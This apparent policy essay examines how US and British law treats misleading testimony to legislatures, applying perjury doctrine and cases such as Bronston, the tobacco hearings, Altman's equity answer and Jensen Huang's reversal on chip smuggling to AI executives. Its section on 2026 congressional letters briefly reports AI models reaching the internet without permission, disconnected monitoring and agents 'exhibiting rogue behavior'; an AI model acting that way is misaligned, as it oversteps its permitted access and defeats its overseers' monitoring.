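False testimony to Congress can be prosecuted under three federal crimes, perjury, false statements and obstruction, each of which normally carries up to five years in prison. The table's information on perjury and false statements comes from the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), and its information on obstruction comes from Verdict's *Will Director of National Intelligence James Clapper Be Prosecuted for Lying* (2013).

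| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury | A sworn witness wilfully said something material that the witness did not believe | One person's word is not enough to prove the answer false without corroboration |
| False statement | Someone knowingly and wilfully lied about a material fact or concealed it, under oath or not | Covers only some of Congress's work, and concealment counts only if there was a duty to disclose |
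| Obstruction | Someone acted with an improper purpose to obstruct a committee's inquiry, for example by misleading it or withholding information | Proving the improper purpose |

A statement is material here if it could influence the committee's decision, even if no member actually believed it.

The false-statement law seems the most useful of the three because it needs no oath, but it has a large gap. Congress' *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996* (1996) limits its use in the legislative branch to administrative matters, such as contracts and legally required documents, and to "any investigation or review" that a committee or similar body conducts under its rules. The Justice Department calls this limit the "legislative function exception". A company's letter about a bill would probably fall outside the law, and so might unsworn testimony at a general hearing on how to regulate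 AI. The oath therefore matters a good deal at such hearings, but witnesses testify unsworn unless the chair or the committee decides otherwise, according to Bopp, Eyler and Richardson (2015), in *Trouble Ahead, Trouble Behind*.

Even a sworn witness can mislead a committee without committing perjury. In the leading case, *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer in bankruptcy proceedings asked the film producer Samuel Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. Bronston said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had, and Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but he had also had a large personal account in Switzerland for about five years. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed his perjury conviction. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the perjury law doesn't cover a literally true answer, even if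 the witness means to mislead, and that it is up to the questioner to press for a specific answer.

A senator often has about five minutes to question a witness, while a lawyer in court can spend an hour. Suppose a senator asks whether Larkfield has ever released a model before finishing its safety tests, and the chief executive replies, "We ran more tests on our latest model than on any before it." That doesn't answer the question, but if it is true, it isn't perjury, so the senator has to notice and ask again. The perjury law doesn't cover withholding the truth either, as Robbins explains in *Perjury by Omission*, so most of the omissions a researcher might find in AI testimony would be legal.

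Contradictory statements don't prove perjury before Congress either. In a federal court or before a grand jury, prosecutors can convict a witness by showing that two sworn statements can't both be true, without proving which is false. The Congressional Research Service notes that this rule applies only to those proceedings. If Larkfield's chief executive swore to one committee that a test took place and swore to another that it didn't, prosecutors would still have to prove which statement was false and that the executive knew it at the time. A well-coded set of statement pairs can help investigators decide where to look, but it can't replace that proof.

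Forecasts and opinions are nearly impossible to prosecute, and they make up most of what AI executives tell legislatures about catastrophic risk and regulation. If Amodei's 2023 forecast to senators about biological weapons turns out to be wrong, that alone won't make it a crime. Altman's "disastrous" was a judgement about a policy. A witness who claims to hold an opinion they don't hold is lying, but proving it would take something like an email from the same week in which they said the opposite. Claims of safety readiness are easier to check, because many are about facts such as whether a company ran a test or monitored a model.

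### Convictions are rare

The Daily Signal's *Before Fauci, Here Are 8 Others Accused of Lying to Congress* quotes the best-known count, from a 2007 law review article by P.J. Meitl, a former congressional aide. He found that only six people had been convicted of perjury or related charges involving Congress in sixty years. Verdict put successful prosecutions at fewer than a dozen over seven decades. The counts cover different periods and may treat guilty pleas and overturned convictions differently, but both are tiny compared with the thousands of witnesses who testify.

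Neither count measures how often witnesses lie, because there would also be few convictions if nearly all of them told the truth. Meitl blamed weak enforcement. According to Verdict, he found that the laws were hard to use, that presidents had pardoned several of those convicted, and that members of Congress were bad at asking questions that would support a later prosecution. His main explanation was a lack of political will.

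The case of James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, supports him. At a Senate hearing in March 2013, Ron Wyden asked Clapper whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Wyden had sent the question in advance. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly." Within three months Edward Snowden's leaks had shown that the agency did, and Clapper had to explain his answer, which he called the "least untruthful" one he could think of. Nobody prosecuted him, although his claim was precise and the evidence against it was strong.

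When prosecutors do act, they often fail. They twice tried the baseball player Roger Clemens for denying to Congress that he had used steroids, but the first trial ended in a mistrial and the second in an acquittal. Verdict observed that most successful cases grew out of larger scandals, such as Watergate and Iran-Contra. The same is true of two later cases, against Michael Cohen and Roger Stone, both connected with the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Cohen pleaded guilty in 2018. A jury convicted Stone in 2019, and President Trump pardoned him the next year.

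The Justice Department decides whom to charge, and it answers to the president. In September 2025 it charged James Comey, a former FBI director and a frequent target of Trump's, with making a false statement to Congress. A judge dismissed the case two months later because the prosecutor who brought it held her post unlawfully. An AI executive's legal risk may therefore depend partly on the company's relationship with the White House.

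The British Parliament relies even less on the criminal law, so an AI executive who misled one of its select committees would risk bad press more than prosecution. The committees can put witnesses on oath but rarely do, and misleading one is a contempt of Parliament, which the House itself judges. In 2016 the House of Commons formally admonished two former *News of the World* executives, Colin Myler and Tom Crone, for misleading a committee about phone hacking, more than four years after the committee accused them. The Commons hasn't fined anyone since 1666. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 also stops courts from questioning what people say in Parliament, so a British court generally couldn't treat a company's testimony to a committee as part of a fraud.

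### Altman's answer about equity

At the May 2023 hearing, after Altman had set out his plan for a licensing agency, Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman, who was under oath, said no. He said he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI."

In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025), Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman, objected that Altman had not disclosed indirect equity in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, held through the startup investor Y Combinator. Marcus also complained that Altman had left out his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which Altman later gave up.

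The complaint about the Startup Fund is the weaker of the two. The fund invested in other companies, so owning it would not give Altman equity in OpenAI. His ownership might still have been relevant to Kennedy's question about money, but OpenAI said Altman owned the fund only as a temporary legal arrangement and had no financial interest in it.

The Y Combinator holding is harder to assess. Owning part of a fund that holds shares in a company is not quite the same as owning the shares, and someone whose pension fund holds Apple stock could truthfully say, "I don't own any Apple shares." But Altman used to run Y Combinator, and he was telling senators about his motives. The size of the stake also matters. If Larkfield's chief executive owned 2% of a fund that owned 0.5% of Larkfield, the executive's indirect share would be 0.01%. With Larkfield worth $30 billion, that would be $3 million,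 which is not much of a reason for someone already very rich to run the company. Marcus doesn't say how much Altman's indirect interest was worth.

A perjury case would almost certainly fail. Prosecutors would have to show that "equity" plainly included an interest held through a fund, and that Altman understood it that way and meant to deceive. They could probably show that the answer was material, since the senators were deciding how much to trust his advice on regulating his own industry.

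Legal or not, Altman's answer was incomplete. He told senators that he had no financial stake in OpenAI's success, and an indirect stake of any size makes that slightly wrong. It is fairest to code this as an omission whose importance depends on the size of the stake, which the subcommittee didn't know. The subcommittee could have asked in a question for the record: "Do you hold any financial interest, directly or through a fund, trust or company, in OpenAI, its affiliates or companies that do business with it, and what is it worth?"

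### The tobacco executives

On April 14, 1994, the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee. Wyden, then a congressman, asked each whether he believed nicotine was not addictive. Six said they did. The seventh, from R.J. Reynolds, said cigarettes did not meet the classic definition of addiction. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1988 that nicotine was addictive.

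Contradictory evidence emerged within weeks, when *The New York Times* reported on leaked documents from Brown & Williamson, one of the companies. In a 1963 memo, its top lawyer had called nicotine "an addictive drug". The Justice Department investigated for several years but brought no perjury charges. The usual explanation is that the executives had testified about their beliefs, as Wyden had asked them to. To convict the head of Brown & Williamson, prosecutors would have had to prove what he privately thought in 1994, and a lawyer's memo from 31 years earlier couldn't do that. If Wyden had asked whether anyone at the company had ever concluded in writing that nicotine was addictive, the executives would have had to state a fact rather than a belief.

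The testimony still mattered in *United States v. Philip Morris*, the Justice Department's 1999 suit against the main tobacco companies under civil racketeering law. In a civil case the government only had to show that its account was more likely true than not, and it could present the 1994 testimony as one episode in a decades-long campaign of denial. It also had an enormous collection of internal documents. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking, including about addiction.

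The companies argued that the constitutional right to petition the government protected some of what they had said. That right normally prevents courts from punishing a company for trying to influence legislation, but in 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington held that it does not protect deliberate falsehoods. An AI company therefore probably could not escape a fraud case just because it had told the lie to Congress.

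The consequences were slow and fairly mild. Courts would not let the government take the companies' past profits. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, which began to appear in newspapers and on television in November 2017, more than 23 years after the hearing. A delay that long would make corrective statements almost useless for AI, where a model can be out of date within a year.

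Like the ExxonMobil study, the tobacco case depended on settled science and internal documents, both of which are mostly missing for AI. Most AI leaders have warned of danger, whereas the tobacco executives denied it, so a similar fraud case against AI companies would have to focus on their reassurances. A court might examine a statement such as OpenAI's claim that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of GPT-5.6 if internal documents cast doubt on it.

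### What Congress asked OpenAI in 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress sought documents like those. On August 3, a Republican and a Democrat asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). A week later, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui sent Altman a letter with 23 numbered questions, most with several parts, and asked for answers by August 24 (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

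Several of the questions are good examples of comparing statements across venues. Altman had said on a podcast that OpenAI "paused training" after the incident, and the members asked whether the pause covered every model or only the prototype involved. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that it had never intended to release this prototype, and asked whether the powerful model OpenAI was reportedly about to show the White House came from the same family.

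Another question concerned tests for long-range autonomy, meaning a model's ability to work by itself for long periods. According to the letter, OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that it lacked robust tests, nearly a year after promising to develop them. The same month, it released a model that it rated as high risk for cybersecurity. It left out certain safeguards in its own framework because, it said, the model lacked long-range autonomy. If the letter is accurate, OpenAI relied on the absence of an ability that it admitted it could not measure well.

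OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. Two days later Casar (2026) wrote back that the response was "insufficient". OpenAI had referred the members to a conference talk, its own public report, the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from other companies. By Casar's account, it had still not said:

- how many times its models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing;
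- whether monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests, as Reuters had reported;
- how it had rated the models under its safety framework, on what date, and whether the required safeguards were in place;
- whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident.

Anthropic received its own list of questions about the incidents it disclosed in July. Rep. Casar's office says Anthropic also failed to fully answer most of them.

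Casar isn't a neutral judge of replies to his own letter, and some of his requests were unreasonable. No company could honestly guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, and releasing complete logs might reveal weaknesses that other attackers could use. But a company can say how it rated a model and when, without much risk to security. OpenAI's failure to do so is hard to excuse, if Casar described its reply fairly.

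OpenAI could leave the questions unanswered without penalty because the members were in the minority party. In a separate letter, 19 members asked Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange hearings with Altman and Amodei, MeriTalk reported. They wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify under oath. As Stanciuc pointed out, the minority can't call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, so the decision was up to Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive. At the end of September, he promised only that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate" on AI, according to Roll Call.

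Josh Hawley's Senate inquiry had better prospects because he belonged to the majority and chaired a subcommittee. His letter of September 9, quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and letting the tests continue anyway. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders had approved restarting the tests in July without understanding what the agents were doing. OpenAI says those leaders were unaware of the earlier warning signs or their significance. Hawley asked for internal messages by October 1, and these could settle who knew what. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI responded publicly that it had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report, but a published report doesn't contain the messages he wanted.

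Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on the same day, citing new reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit and that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Members of both parties had therefore compared OpenAI's claims with outside evidence within two months of the breach, much faster than in the tobacco case, though they got few new answers.

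### Jensen Huang changes his position

Nvidia's chips train most of the leading AI models, and US law restricts their sale to China. In May 2025 Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the chips there (Droulers, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, 2025). He declined to appear at a public Senate hearing in June 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify*, 2026).

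Huang's testimony that December is the clearest recent example of an executive changing position under questioning, though it concerned smuggling rather than catastrophic risk. On December 1 he answered questions from House members under oath for nearly twelve hours. Representative Greg Meeks said afterwards that Huang now agreed that some chips had been diverted to China. Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) described this as a reversal of years of denials. On December 3 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." AP's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling to China* reports that he blamed leaks in a complicated supply chain and insisted that Nvidia had followed export law and never knowingly diverted chips.

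The dates Huang gave make his earlier denial look worse. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he first learned in 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, was diverting chips to China. So when he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, he already knew about the investigation. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. An investigation isn't proof, and Huang may have meant that nobody had shown him any evidence. But he left out the investigation, which his listeners would have wanted to know about.

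Huang probably changed his answer partly because the question was about facts. Lawmakers could ask whether chips had reached China and ask again when he avoided the point. In the House interview, he accepted that there was evidence of smuggling and stopped short of repeating his old denials only after repeated follow-up questions, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Senators could not press a witness in the same way about an estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

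The interview also shows how a careful witness can reduce the legal risk of testifying. The committee counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", or about one every three minutes. Some may have been honest, since nobody remembers every customer. But to charge Huang over one of them, a prosecutor would have to prove that he did remember. The committee also highlighted testimony that he routinely deletes his messages, which leaves fewer documents to check his memory against.

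On December 2, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified for nine hours. Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, said Teter's testimony "absolutely" contradicted Jensen Huang's, while Nvidia said it built on Huang's, according to Paoletto (2026) in *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*. Judging whether the two accounts conflict requires both transcripts. Questioning two people separately about the same events is a good technique, and Congress could use it with an AI company's chief executive and its head of safety.

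Congress has not yet imposed a penalty. Senators called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board and the commerce secretary, and Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott told Nvidia to preserve all its documents on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The hearings followed reports about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Without those reports, Huang might never have had to explain his old denials. This fits Verdict's observation about when Congress pursues false testimony.

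### State laws and a lawsuit

California's SB 53 created a different way to punish false claims about AI risk. Since January 2026 it has banned developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

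The ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so it could apply to an answer like Bronston's. Suppose Larkfield tells a committee that it tests every model for biological risk before release, but omits that it released its latest model after the model failed the test. The statement is literally true, so it isn't perjury, but it gives a false picture of how Larkfield manages the risk. California's attorney general could argue that Larkfield broke the law. Prosecutors under the perjury statute would have to prove a witness's state of mind, whereas under the ban the company would have to defend its statement as honest and reasonable.

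It is uncertain whether SB 53's ban can apply to testimony before a legislature. The ban doesn't exclude testimony, but a company would probably argue that the constitutional right to petition the government protects what it tells Congress. Under the *Philip Morris* ruling, that right does not protect deliberate falsehoods. But SB 53 also covers statements that are merely careless, so a court might refuse to apply that part to testimony.

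The fines are also small, at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's share offering raised roughly 81,000 times that amount. Only the attorney general can seek the fines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, contains a similar ban, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A finding that a company had misled the public about catastrophic risk would probably hurt it more than the fine, particularly if it was trying to sell AI to banks or governments. Investors could also use the finding in their own lawsuit.

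In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

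These plaintiffs are using the companies' admissions against them, whereas the government in the tobacco case used the companies' denials. They don't need to show that any leader lied. Their argument is stronger if the warnings were sincere, because it is harder for a company to justify building a product it believes could threaten humanity. They still have to persuade a judge that the development is unlawful, which a warning doesn't establish, and that a court should halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to restrict. Even if they lose, the suit gives company lawyers a new reason to review chief executives' essays before publication.

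### Would companies say less?

A company that has often warned about catastrophe gives the plaintiffs more to quote than one that has said little, so on the current record the suit is more awkward for Anthropic than for Meta. If the legal system puts companies at a disadvantage for candour but not for silence, they will tend to be less candid, and Anthropic's prospectus already lists that disadvantage as a risk. Bopp and colleagues, two of whom were lawyers at a firm that advises companies facing congressional investigations, urge those companies to be more cautious in such inquiries because the executive branch has become more willing to punish misleading answers.

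AI leaders have shown little sign so far of no longer warning about risks. Amodei and Altman both gave strong warnings between September and November 2026. But the lawsuit is only a few weeks old, and any effect may first appear where outsiders can't see it, in what employees write down or what lawyers cut from a witness's prepared statement.

How companies describe risks depends partly on the kind of liability they face. Securities law encourages long, vague lists of risks. Perjury law punishes only false answers, so a nervous witness says "I do not recall". SB 53 also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so they can't avoid the law by saying nothing. They could still write vaguer frameworks to make their commitments harder to break.

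Legislators could treat facts and forecasts differently. They could require companies to state facts, such as which tests a model failed and when, and penalize false answers. For forecasts, they could promise that a good-faith estimate will not by itself create liability, much as the 1995 securities law protects many predictions by listed companies. Amodei could then give a committee his estimate of the odds of catastrophe without worrying that a plaintiff would use it against him in court. Victims of an AI accident might fairly object that an executive's estimate shows what the company knew. A narrower rule could let courts consider the estimate as evidence of knowledge but not as proof of wrongdoing.

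Witnesses also need a safe way to correct mistakes. Under the perjury law that covers Congress, taking back a false answer is no defence, although an immediate correction can suggest that the witness didn't mean to lie. The Congressional Research Service says the false-statement law has no safe harbour for corrections either. A cautious lawyer may therefore tell a witness who discovers an error a week after a hearing that it is safer to say nothing. Congress could give witnesses 30 days to correct their testimony without penalty and print each correction beside the original answer. Some witnesses might abuse this by lying at the hearing, when reporters are watching, and quietly correcting the transcript a month later. A committee could discourage that by announcing each correction publicly and calling the witness back to explain it.
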